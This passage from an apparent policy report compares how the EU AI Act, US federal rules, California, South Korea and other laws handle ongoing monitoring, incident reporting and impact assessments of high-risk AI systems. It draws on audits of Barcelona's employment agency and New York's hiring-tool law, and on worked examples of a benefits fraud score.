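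High-risk systems must record events automatically. Deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Six months would be too short for the fraud score. If the system flags a claim in January, the agency refuses it in April, and the claimant appeals in August, an agency that keeps logs for only six months will already have deleted the record of the flag. The agency could be in breach, because a period that ends before most appeals is hardly appropriate to the system's purpose, but the claimant would still have lost the evidence.

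The 2026 amendment allows deployers, in exceptional cases, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems. The European Union justified the change in the amendment's preamble by noting that deployers' own actions can also cause bias. The agency could therefore ask a sample of claimants about their ethnicity instead of guessing it from surnames. It would have to establish that other data, including anonymised or synthetic data, would not be good enough, and delete the answers once it had corrected the bias. The permission does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

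The amendment also requires the Commission to cover Article 26 in its guidelines on the high-risk rules. The Commission could use them to explain how much monitoring a deployer should do when the provider's instructions include little about it.

### Reporting serious incidents

Article 73 applies after serious harm has occurred. Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

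- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A deployer that identifies such an incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The provider must report to the authority in the country where the incident happened as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The final deadline is normally 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This falls to ten days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states.

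A provider that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later attempts to find the cause. The market surveillance authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report.

This procedure suits a surgical robot better than a fraud score. Suppose a claimant with irregular earnings is evicted because a mistaken flag held up her housing benefit. The eviction counts as a serious incident only if it seriously harms her health or property, or if the case involved a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as discrimination or data protection law. Irregular earnings are not a protected characteristic, so to establish discrimination the provider would have to work out whether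 the score indirectly disadvantaged a protected group, such as an ethnic minority, and whether the agency could justify it. Few companies will want to conclude within 15 days that their own product contributed to unlawful discrimination.

Incident reporting is also poorly suited to gradual harm. The roughly 900 needless investigations of claimants with irregular earnings each year are spread over the year, and possibly none is serious enough to report by itself.

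Official guidance could help with such cases, but it is late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by August 2025. The Commission opened a draft for comment that September, with a deadline of 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It still presented the guidance as a draft in May 2026, and no final version is known to have followed. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that should let authorities identify harmful patterns. According to the law firm Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*, the draft counts misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as possible incidents or malfunctions. These would have to be reported only if they led to one of the listed harms.

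Article 73 requires some providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. This limit applies to makers of medical devices, which have their own reporting rules, and to providers of Annex III systems that are subject to equivalent reporting duties under other EU laws.

The 2026 amendment redirected some reports to the AI Office, which now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. If an Irish company sells a hiring assistant built on its own model and the assistant causes a serious incident in Spain, the company reports to the AI Office. The AI Office must pass the information to the authority in Ireland, where the company is based, but the amendment does not expressly require it to tell the Spanish authority.

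### The rules for US federal agencies

The United States has no general law on high-risk AI systems, but the federal government has rules for its own systems. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued them in April 2025 in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21. The memorandum replaced one from the previous administration, and a future administration could replace it without going through Congress.

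A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a "principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to things like housing, credit, jobs and government services. The definition also covers effects on critical infrastructure and strategic assets. A use with human oversight can still be high-impact. If the benefits agency were a US federal agency, its fraud score would probably qualify, because a flag leads to an investigation and may delay a payment. The agency could still argue that the investigator's findings, rather than the score, are the principal basis for refusing a claim.

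M-25-21 lists categories of AI use that are presumed to be high-impact. An official who thinks a particular use in one of these categories is not high-impact must explain why in writing to the agency's Chief AI Officer, and the agency must publish a summary of the decision. Agencies must follow seven minimum practices for high-impact uses.

| Practice | What the agency must do | When |
|---|---|---|
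| Testing | Test for expected real-world results and plan how to reduce risks; without access to the code or data, query the system or ask the vendor to run test data | Before launch |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, benefits, data, costs and effects on privacy and civil rights, with an independent review and a signature accepting the risk | Before launch, then periodically "as appropriate" |
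| Monitoring | Test the system and have people review it for harm, including harm from changes in the data or context | Ongoing, "where feasible" |
| Training | Train and assess the staff who act on the output | Periodically, at an interval the agency chooses |
| Human oversight | Provide suitable oversight and accountability, and a fail-safe where practicable | Throughout use |
| Appeals | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate" | After a harmful decision |
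| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate, and use what they say | During design and use |

The impact assessment must include a schedule for reassessment and procedures for reassessing the system after a significant modification. Unlike the EU's "substantial modification", "significant modification" also covers changes in the conditions or context of use that make earlier evaluations misleading. The influx of freelancers in the earlier example could be such a change.

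The independent reviewer must not have helped develop the system, but works for the same agency. The agency attaches the reviewer's comments to the assessment and shows them to the official who decides whether to accept the risk. That official can accept it even if the reviewer objects. M-25-21 sets no maximum interval between reassessments, so an agency could wait five years before the next one.

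Chief AI Officers can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system. They must explain in writing that following the practice would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". They must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certify every year that it is still valid, and publish a summary. A waiver has no final expiry date. Pilots are exempt from the practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer approves them, but M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length. Agencies must still apply the practices to these pilots where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out.

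Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the practices M-25-21 requires. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. This duty to stop is much clearer than the one in Article 26 of the AI Act, because a missing impact assessment is enough to trigger it, even if no one has found a risk. But the agency itself decides whether it complies, and M-25-21 provides no penalty if that decision is wrong.

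Agencies send OMB an inventory of their AI uses each year and publish a version of it, but OMB does not routinely see the impact assessments themselves. According to OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), the form has multiple-choice questions on whether the agency has completed an impact assessment and whether it has a process for ongoing monitoring. The agency describes the potential impacts in its own words. These questions apply only to high-impact systems in full use, so agencies do not have to answer them for pilots.

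Agencies may also report 20 common uses collectively, such as drafting documents or summarising long reports. A high-impact use still needs its own entry. But if nobody at the agency notices that caseworkers now rely on summaries of medical reports to decide disability claims, that use may be covered only by a general statement that the agency uses AI to summarise documents.

### California's risk assessments

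Unlike M-25-21, California's rules cover private companies. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted them under the state's consumer privacy law, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to businesses with annual revenue above about $26.6 million and to some smaller ones that handle or sell a lot of personal data. They do not cover public benefits agencies.

A business must carry out a risk assessment before it uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision about someone's employment, education, housing, healthcare or access to financial services. Other activities require one too, such as selling personal data or training certain systems on it. The assessment describes the purpose, the data, the system's logic, the benefits, the harm to people's privacy and the safeguards. Its stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks to privacy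 outweigh its benefits.

The business must review each assessment at least once every three years. After a material change, it must update the assessment as soon as feasible and within 45 days. A change is material if it creates a new harm, makes a known harm larger or more likely, or weakens a safeguard. For processing that began before 2026 and continues, the business has until the end of 2027 to complete its first assessment.

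Each April, businesses must tell the regulator how many assessments they conducted or updated in the previous year and which types of personal data these covered. The first filing, due by 1 April 2028, covers both 2026 and 2027. An executive must declare under penalty of perjury that the information is true. Businesses must hand over the full assessments only if the regulator or the state's attorney general demands them, and then within 30 days. They do not have to publish the assessments or the filings.

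The definition of automated decision-making leaves out many systems because it covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A hiring tool is outside the definition if a recruiter understands its output, considers it with other information and has the authority to overrule it. This rewards genuine human review, but it also tempts companies to describe a quick glance as review. The rule lists lending among its significant decisions, but it will reach fewer loan applications than one would expect, because much of the data that banks collect from borrowers is covered by a federal financial privacy law and is therefore exempt.

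### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so its duties for high-impact AI already apply, unlike the EU's high-risk rules. The Act defines high-impact AI by how it is used, and the uses it covers include healthcare, hiring, loan screening, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, and decisions about eligibility for public services. A company must check in advance whether its system is high-impact and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm.

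The company must then set up and run a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, have people supervise the system, and keep records of these measures. Risk management is a continuing duty, but the Act does not specify how often it must be repeated. Under the Act's enforcement decree, the company must post the main points of its measures on its website and keep the records for five years.

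The duty to assess impact is much weaker. The Act requires companies only to "endeavour" to assess the effects of high-impact AI on people's basic rights before they offer it. They do not have to complete the assessment, repeat it or send it to the ministry. Public bodies must give preference to products that have been through an assessment, which may persuade companies that sell to the government to carry one out.

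These duties apply to companies that develop AI or offer products and services based on it. An employer that buys a hiring tool for its own recruitment generally counts as a "user" and has no comparable duties. South Korean civil society groups have objected that this leaves out the employers, hospitals and banks whose decisions affect people most directly.

The ministry can investigate a company and order it to correct a violation. It can fine a company that ignores the order up to 30 million won (about $20,000). But it has promised not to impose fines for at least the Act's first year, so that year will probably show more about companies' willingness to cooperate than about the effect of penalties.

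### Other laws that require repeated assessment

Some narrower laws are stricter about how often reviews must be repeated. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, makers of medium- and high-risk devices, which include much diagnostic software, must write a report that weighs the device's benefits against the risks seen in use. They must update it every year for the riskier classes and at least every two years for class IIa, the lowest class that needs one, and make it available to the outside body that certifies the device. Article 72 of the AI Act has no equivalent deadline.

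The EU's Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise work, such as food delivery, through an app. At least every two years, these companies must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives. The representatives receive the results, and workers and national authorities can ask for them. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the company must take steps, which may include changing the system or no longer using it. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

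The General Data Protection Regulation sets no fixed interval for reviewing a data protection impact assessment, but organisations must review it at least when the risk changes. The benefits agency already has this duty for its fraud score, even if the AI Act's timetable changes.

In the United States, Connecticut has required a state department since 2024 to conduct ongoing assessments of state agencies' AI systems for unlawful discrimination. Colorado has repealed a law that would have required deployers in many sectors to complete yearly impact assessments, but its insurance regulator still requires yearly reports from insurers that use outside consumer data in their algorithms.

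### One change under different laws

| Rule | Who must act | How often | What the regulator receives | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Continuously | The monitoring plan, if it asks | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Continuously; must also act on a risk or serious incident | Notice of the risk or incident; yearly reports on remote biometric identification after the event | Nothing from the monitoring |
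| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider | After a serious incident, within 2, 10 or 15 days | An incident report | Nothing |
| M-25-21 | US federal agency | Ongoing monitoring; reassessment at intervals the agency sets and after significant modifications | A yearly inventory; waivers within 30 days | The inventory and summaries of waivers, with some exceptions |
| California | Larger businesses | Every three years, and within 45 days of a material change | A yearly count and sworn statement; full assessments if it asks | Nothing |
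| South Korea | Companies that develop or offer high-impact AI | Continuous risk management; one voluntary assessment | Records, if it investigates | Main points of the safety measures |
| Platform Work Directive | Companies that organise work through apps | At least every two years | The evaluation, if it asks | Nothing, but workers can see it |

In the earlier invented example of a hiring tool, the impact ratio for women fell from 0.94 in January to 0.72 in June because more female applicants had gaps in their work history. Under the AI Act, once its high-risk rules apply, the vendor's monitoring should detect the fall, provided employers share data on applicants' sex with the vendor. The fall would count as a serious incident only if it involved a breach of EU law on fundamental rights. An employer could argue that the tool's penalty for gaps was justified and report nothing.

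A US federal agency using the same tool would have to monitor its applicants for such changes and decide whether its assessment was still valid. In its next inventory, the agency would tell OMB that it had a monitoring process, but not whether its applicants had changed since January.

In California, the fall would probably be a material change, since it makes a known harm more likely. If the tool rejected applicants without real human review, the employer would have 45 days to update its assessment. The employer's filing with the regulator would eventually count one more updated assessment. In South Korea, the vendor would have to address the problem as part of its risk management. The employer has the applicants' data but would have no duty under the AI Basic Act to tell the vendor about the problem.

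## Who can monitor a system that one organisation builds and another uses?

The benefits agency and its software company each know things about the fraud score that the other does not. The company knows what data trained the score and when the score changed. The agency sees the claims, the claimants and the investigators' decisions. If a claimant later loses her flat, her landlord and the court know about it, but the company and the agency may not.

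### How a harmful update goes unnoticed

Suppose the company retrains the score in March, and the new version gives more weight to mismatches between payslips and bank deposits. People with several jobs often have such mismatches. Over the next year, the system wrongly flags 1,100 honest claimants with irregular earnings instead of 900, and 400 other honest claimants instead of 600. The totals stay the same, at 2,000 flags and 500 frauds. But an honest claimant with irregular earnings is now 11 times as likely as other honest claimants to face a needless investigation, up from six times.

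The company tests the new version before release. Its test data do not show who has irregular earnings, so the company finds only that overall accuracy has not fallen. It sends the agency a release note about "improved use of bank data", which the IT department files. Investigators notice more taxi drivers and cleaners among their cases, but each handles only a few dozen, and they record the results in software that the company can't see. A claimant whose payment is late doesn't know the cause, so she complains about the delay, and the complaints team treats it as a payment problem.

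The agency could have found the pattern in its own data by comparing wrongful flags for each type of earnings before and after March. But it had no reason to look, and the company, which knew about the change, had no data on earnings. Under the AI Act, the provider's monitoring should draw on information from deployers, as *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) notes. In practice, the two organisations have to agree on which figures the agency will send and how often.

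### An audit of Barcelona's employment agency

Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, encountered this problem while auditing Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an analyst at the agency turns the requirements into filters and keywords and uses them to search TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst draws up a shortlist from the matches TalentClue returns, and the employer interviews candidates and makes the final choice.

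Galdón-Clavell, of the auditing firm Eticas, analysed about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record paired a candidate with a vacancy and showed how far the candidate got. The records included age, education, country of origin and the vacancy's salary band, but not skills or work experience, and 24 per cent lacked the candidate's gender. The audit compared the candidates with Barcelona's labour force. It then calculated impact ratios, as New York's auditors do, but separately for different salaries, contracts and ages.

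Women made up 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired. This difference was not statistically significant, but the gender balance was less even on the shortlists.

| Vacancies or candidates | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
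| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Women's profiles also matched vacancies with lower pay. The average minimum salary was €1,147 lower than for men, and a gap remained in 15 of 20 sectors. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6 per cent of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the data. The audit could not establish whether the agency had failed to reach them or someone had removed them from the dataset.

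Some of the other results are less reliable. Analysts shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the rate for men, but this is based on only 285 records. The figures on country of origin are inconsistent, because a forwarding rate of 0.077 per cent in a group of 242 would be less than one person. The reassuring figure on hiring is also doubtful, because the agency does not systematically collect results from employers after sending them a shortlist.

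The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from roughly 18 to 9 per cent. Halving both groups' rates would have reduced the gap to about 3.3 points, so the lower overall rate explains only part of the improvement. An auditor who visited in only one of those years would not have seen the trend.

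TalentClue did not disclose to the agency or the auditor how it matches and ranks candidates, or whether it had tested the platform for fairness. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did so, or whom the searches left out. Galdón-Clavell therefore could not say whether the disparities came from the pool of candidates, the platform or the analysts. The agency needs to know the source, because retraining analysts will not help if the ranking causes the disparities.

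A more open supplier would have solved only part of the problem, because Barcelona Activa itself kept no record of the keywords its analysts chose or their reasons for rejecting people. It could start recording both without TalentClue's permission.

### What the two organisations can agree

Galdón-Clavell recommends that public agencies make access to documentation, test results and operational data a condition of purchase. For the fraud score, four contract terms would have made the March update much easier to catch:

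- The company gives notice before each change and says which inputs it affects.
- The company reports error rates for groups the agency names, or provides a test copy on which the agency can run its own cases.
- Every score carries a version number, in a log that the agency can export.
- An outside auditor may test the system and publish the results.

A shared log could record, for each claim, a code in place of the claimant's name, the version of the score, the type of earnings, the result of any investigation and the number of days the agency withheld payment. The company would then learn which flags were wrong, and the agency could compare versions.

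Sharing data on ethnicity or health is harder. Under the Council of the EU's (2026) text of the amendment to the AI Act, deployers that use such data to look for bias may not transmit it to other parties or give them access. The agency would have to calculate the error rates itself and send the company only totals for groups large enough that nobody could identify a claimant.

Deployers that pool their results can detect patterns that each has too few cases to find alone. The earlier betting test needed about 118 pairs of completed investigations to detect the smaller of its two gaps. A small town that completes five such pairs a month would need almost two years to reach that number, while ten such towns together would need less than three months. They should compare claimants within the same town, because otherwise a difference between a strict town and a lenient one could look like a difference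 between groups. Pooling can also hide a problem that exists in only one town.

The company is well placed to pool the data because it serves all the towns, but it has a commercial reason to play down a bad result. An association of towns could do the work instead.

A small town may not have the bargaining power to get any of these terms. Standard clauses can help, and a European network of public buyers has drafted a set with the European Commission's support. Towns also have more bargaining power when they buy together.

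Article 25 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The 2026 amendment added AI models to the list of components. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

This duty will start with the other high-risk rules, but it leaves a large gap for the agency. The agreement is between the provider and its suppliers, so it gives the agency, as deployer, no right to see the information. The agency still has to negotiate its own contract.

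Article 25 also applies when someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by adapting a general chatbot to assess benefit claims. The original provider must then supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and give access for testing. The provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying beforehand that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

### When the underlying model changes

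Many systems now depend on a third organisation. Suppose the software company starts using a general-purpose language model to summarise claimants' bank statements for the fraud score. The model's developer knows how the model works and when it changes, but probably doesn't know that the benefits agency depends on it.

For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo on a checklist for hiring systems built on another company's model. They point out that the model's developer must give regulators a detailed account of its training and design choices, but need only give a higher-level description to companies that build on the model, even though those companies are legally responsible for the finished system. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for agreements under Article 25,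 but had not done so when Punzi and colleagues wrote in November 2026.

It can even be hard to know which model is running. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine offer names for specific versions, but only two publish a list showing which version each general name currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the general name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Seven of the nine publish safety measurements, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one the developer tested.

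Staying on a fixed version solves only part of this, because a developer can change a model's behaviour without changing the model itself, by altering the hidden instructions it receives, the filters on its answers or the way requests are routed. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers disclose such changes within a fixed period, and run a full new evaluation when a change shifts the model's capabilities or refusals beyond a set limit. Stronger proof than disclosure is technically possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so a customer can check that it is identical to the one tested.

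Customers can also check from outside whether a model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that repeatedly sends a model the single letter "x" and asks for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. Some services also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which the method averages over several requests and compares with those from an earlier batch. It then shuffles the two batches together many times to see how often chance alone produces a difference that large.

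In laboratory tests, this method detected changes as small as a single step of further training. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. However, only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned the probabilities. New hardware can also set off an alarm, and an alarm doesn't show whether the change matters to claimants. The software company could respond to an alarm by rerunning its tests of error rates for each group.

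*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that organisations using hosted models run such tests automatically and block any update that fails. They can block an update only while the old version is still available. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how open-source applications moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had retired. An estimated 82 per cent of the changes came after the shutdown date. Human coders classed only 40 per cent of these late changes as repairs to a working product, so not all of the applications had broken.

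Some applications failed without showing an error. One that identified dog breeds began to return "Golden Retriever" every time, because its code turned the error message about the missing model into a fixed answer. A fraud-scoring system with similar code could flag every bank statement as suspicious, or none.

Longer notice seems to reduce late changes. When one OpenAI service ended with a year's notice, only 13 per cent of changes came late, compared with 89 per cent for Anthropic models with 60 to 114 days' notice. The 13 per cent figure comes from a single service that took a lot of work to replace, which may itself have encouraged planning. But Kim also found the relationship across other retirements.

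Sixty days include about 43 working days. If the software company takes 15 of them to adapt its product to a new model, the agency has about 28 left for a full reassessment, which takes 30 in the earlier example. The agency should therefore ask for the right to suspend the summaries and process claims without them until it finishes the reassessment.

### AI agents that act across several firms

An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out a series of actions with little human involvement. Suppose the benefits agency uses one to handle flagged claims. The agent looks up the claimant's address in a commercial database, asks a mailing firm to send her a request for bank statements, waits three weeks for a reply, and then tells the payment software to stop her benefit.

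If the address is out of date, the claimant never gets the letter. The database company's log shows a successful search, the mailing firm's log shows a letter sent, the payment software's log shows a valid instruction, and the agent's own record shows no response from the claimant. Each record is accurate, but nobody can see the mistake without combining them and checking whether the letter arrived.

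Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, describe a "many-hands problem", in which no participant has complete information or responsibility for the resulting risk. They note that firms supplying an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the AI Act, so the Act relies mainly on contracts to obtain their cooperation. Incident reporting is also difficult, because the provider must link the harm to its system when several firms each hold part of the evidence.

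Gardhouse and colleagues argue that authorities need to keep track of how agents behave after release. An agent's behaviour depends on its tools, its permissions and the place where it works, so many risks appear only after release and change as the agent takes on new tasks. But the AI Act relies largely on reports that authorities receive before release, and providers can generally meet the duty to update their documents through periodic reports. A report can be accurate when the provider writes it and still omit the behaviour that matters most. As a first step, Gardhouse and colleagues suggest pooling the information collected under the Act in the AI Office or another central body.

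One of their examples supports the first part of the argument. In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude ran a vending machine in the company's offices, and did much better after improvements to the model and its supervision. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. Newer models may do better, but a report on how the system performed at Anthropic would still have been a poor guide to how it would perform at the newspaper.

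The case for continuing access is less straightforward, because the agent's logs would contain bank statements, addresses and letters about suspected fraud. If every agency streamed its logs to an authority, the authority would hold a second copy of these sensitive records, and a leak could expose claimants from every agency, including people whom the agent had treated correctly.

The number of staff an authority needs depends on how many of the system's actions it checks. Suppose 500 agencies each use an agent on 2,000 flagged claims a year, and the agent takes 40 actions per claim. If an official needs five minutes to check each action, checking all 40 million would take about 2,000 full-time staff. The AI Office had about 125 staff for all of its work in late 2025. Checking every action in one claim out of a thousand would take only two people, but they would probably miss a fault that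 affects one claim in 10,000, or 100 people a year.

Software could search all the logs for known warning signs, such as a stopped payment with no proof that a letter arrived. The logs could stay with each agency, which would send the authority monthly totals and an immediate alert when a warning sign appears. The authority would request full records only for those cases and a random sample. It would learn of problems much sooner than from a yearly report, without copying every claimant's file. It would still miss faults that nobody had thought to search for unless they turned up in the sample, and it would have to trust each agency to keep complete logs.

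## Are required assessments carried out?

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of required assessments that organisations carry out. Examples of missing or doubtful work come from New York City's law on hiring tools, a US federal deadline in April 2026 and Canada's published assessments. An overall rate is hard to calculate because four different failures can look much the same from outside.

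| Failure | How it might happen at the benefits agency | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| No assessment | The agency starts using the fraud score without one | Nothing |
| Assessment not published | The agency assesses the score but keeps the result to itself | Nothing |
| System classified out of scope | The agency decides that investigators make the real decision, so the rules do not apply | Nothing, or an entry for a low-risk system |
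| Assessment wrong | The agency publishes a statement that flags never delay payments, although they do | A complete document |

The absence of a published assessment can be lawful. For example, Article 27 of the AI Act does not require deployers to publish the full assessment, and an agency that classifies its system as out of scope may be right.

### New York's missing audits

Local Law 144 requires New York City employers to publish a yearly bias audit of certain hiring tools. A bias audit is much narrower than an impact assessment, but the law is a useful test of compliance because employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

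For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for these audits in autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect. The students acted as job seekers and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice that tells candidates about the tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses.

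A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law. The employer might not use such a tool, might not have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might have sent its notices by email, or posted everything on a page the students never found. It might also have decided that the law did not apply, or have paid for an audit and withheld it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell how many do not.

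The compliance rate therefore depends on how many of the 267 employers used a covered tool, which nobody knows. Assuming that all 14 audits came from employers the law covers and that the students missed none, the rate would be about 50% if 10% of the employers used such a tool, but only about 10% if 50% did.

The researchers' partner, Consumer Reports, emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it complied by not using automated tools for jobs in New York City, though it used them elsewhere.

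Employers have a lot of room to conclude that the law doesn't cover their tools. The lawyer Reid Skibell told Law360 that they can "sort of unilaterally opt out". The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence, such as a recruiter's judgement. Two employers could use identical software, and only the one whose recruiters give the score more weight than any other factor would need an audit. Job seekers can't see how recruiters weigh a score.

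Some employers also appear to withhold audits. In interviews for a related study, several auditing firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial incentive to do this, because the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published audit with a low impact ratio could help rejected applicants bring a more expensive lawsuit. One employer took down a report that showed impact ratios below 0.8 for two groups. It may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York, but it did not answer the researchers' questions.

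### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. The collection had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of job. Only about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry survey found that more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants. Much of that software may not be covered by the law, so these figures don't give a compliance rate.

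The researchers also found a 2024 renewal for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other organisations may have stopped using their tools, and an audit from December 2023 would not yet have been due for its yearly renewal. Old reports were hard to trace because employers or auditors often replaced them with new ones at the same web address.

Many published audits contain very little information about how a tool treats real applicants. The law allows auditors to use test data when an employer has too little data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores at random, which could reveal nothing about the tool. Others used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. In some reports, the selection rate did not match the applicant and selection counts in the same table.

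Missing information was a more common problem. The law requires employers to disclose when they first used the tool, but 86 per cent of the audits did not contain the date. In 83 per cent, the auditor did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Where an audit gave the number of these applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated how they could change the impact ratios. On the extreme assumption that they all belonged to the group whose ratio was being calculated, 70 per cent of the ratios could be below 0.8. Even if they were spread across the groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, 28 per cent could be below 0.8.

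Most of these weaknesses are legal. For instance, an employer can legally post an audit that pools data from many companies and includes little or none of the employer's own. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appeared to include results from the same analyses of tools made by the vendor HireVue. An applicant to JetBlue can't tell from the company's report how much of it concerns JetBlue.

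The two studies report different rates of disparity mainly because they count different things, though the later study also covers more audits. Wright and colleagues found nine impact ratios below 0.8 among 386, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one in 53 per cent of audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report, so many reports will contain a low ratio even if low ratios are rare.

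### How New York City enforced the law

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work between July 2023 and June 2025. The audit called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

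The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned audit quality, auditor independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results. (The firm behind their article, DCI Consulting, sells bias audits and produced the HireVue reports mentioned above.) The department had not used its formal investigation procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

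The 17 violations are potential ones, and a single company could account for several, so the figure does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The department took the companies' names from lists of employers that had already published an audit. The comparison is good evidence that the department missed defects in published audits, but it provides no evidence about employers that published none.

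The department relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and complaints rarely reached it. The Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 hotline with test complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls were misdirected. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, reports 12 test calls, and two real complaints in two years. Twelve calls are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely, but enough to show that the hotline was unreliable.

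Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, had told the City Council in June 2025 that the department had not received many complaints. She also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration that passed the law had given it no new resources for the work (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Given the problems with the hotline, the small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were complying.

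In its reply to the Comptroller, the department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks on whether employers renew their audits, and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to research why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and cited limited resources.

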